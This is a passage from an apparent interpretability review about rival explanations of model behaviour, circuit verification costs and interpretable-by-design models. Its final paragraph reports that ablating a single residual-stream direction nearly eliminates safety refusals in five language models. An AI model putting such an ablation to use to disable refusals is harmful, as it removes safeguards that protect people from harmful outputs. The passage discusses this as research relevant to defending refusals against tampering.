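*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose which to rely on, if any. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. These participants had no list of experiments that would distinguish between the explanations, so a report like the specimen might help them more. Still, the result is a good reason not to give readers only a list of explanations.

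Two other studies tested decision aids that show evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending one. In the two experiments in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people made more accurate decisions with such an aid than with a recommendation and an explanation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, though they also rejected slightly more of its correct advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in performance, and its participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

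A tool can show several explanations without giving them all equal space. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) presents a dashboard that puts one model's three most important inputs next to the three that most often rank highest across the near-equal models. Even a measure of disagreement might be useful, because *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proposes that when equally accurate models disagree, any one model's explanation is less likely to match the real relationships in the data. Li's tool combines its set of explanations into one. It improved predictions of which customers would leave a company, how long patients would survive and what viewers would click on. But it is designed to describe patterns in the data rather than a model's internal workings, and combining "head A does it" with "head B does it" could produce a mechanism that neither explanation supports.

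### Near-duplicates and cost

A list of explanations can also be long because many of them are nearly the same. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), a study of near-equal sparse models, inputs 599 and 600 seem almost interchangeable, but a model with one counts as different from a model with the other. Makou and colleagues found whole circuits that differed in their connections but not in what they did. It makes sense to group candidates that predict the same results for every planned experiment and show one from each group, along with the group's size and the parts that vary, which still matter to anyone who wants to know where in the network the computation happens.

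Counting how often each component appears is a common way to summarise a list of circuits, but it can mislead. If every circuit needs either head A or head B, each head may appear in only half of the circuits. Both heads then look optional, although removing both would break every circuit.

The amount of compute needed to check a claim depends on the claim. Some controls take a single forward pass or less, and resampling can reuse stored activations. A control for circuit discovery takes more compute, because the whole search has to run again on each random network. He and colleagues measured how many interventions it took to confirm claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most k heads is enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. In about nine cases out of ten, the number fell within the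 range they had predicted from a pilot study. Showing that no single head was enough took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. It therefore takes fairly little compute to confirm that a short explanation works, and much more to confirm that no shorter one does.

Scoring candidate explanations on too few prompts can put the wrong ones on a list. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of scoring circuits on 100 prompts and found that it accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time.

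A different response is to train models that leave less room for rival explanations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model whose output scores are an exact sum of contributions, many of them from labelled concepts. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the sum covers only the last step, so there can still be several explanations of how the rest of the network arrives at those concepts.

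### When one explanation is enough

On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps someone do something, so one useful explanation is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this view but points out that a test of usefulness also needs controls and a measure of uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues add that success on one benchmark doesn't show when the explanation will keep working.

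A single explanation is often enough for generating ideas, since later experiments can correct it. It is also enough for predicting behaviour on familiar inputs if all the candidate explanations make the same predictions there. It isn't enough for claiming to have found *the* mechanism, for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs where the candidates disagree, or for claiming that a model has no other way of doing something.

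He and colleagues confirmed in five language models that removing one direction from the residual stream lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Someone who wants to switch off refusals needs only one such direction, but someone who wants to protect refusals from tampering has to know about all of them.
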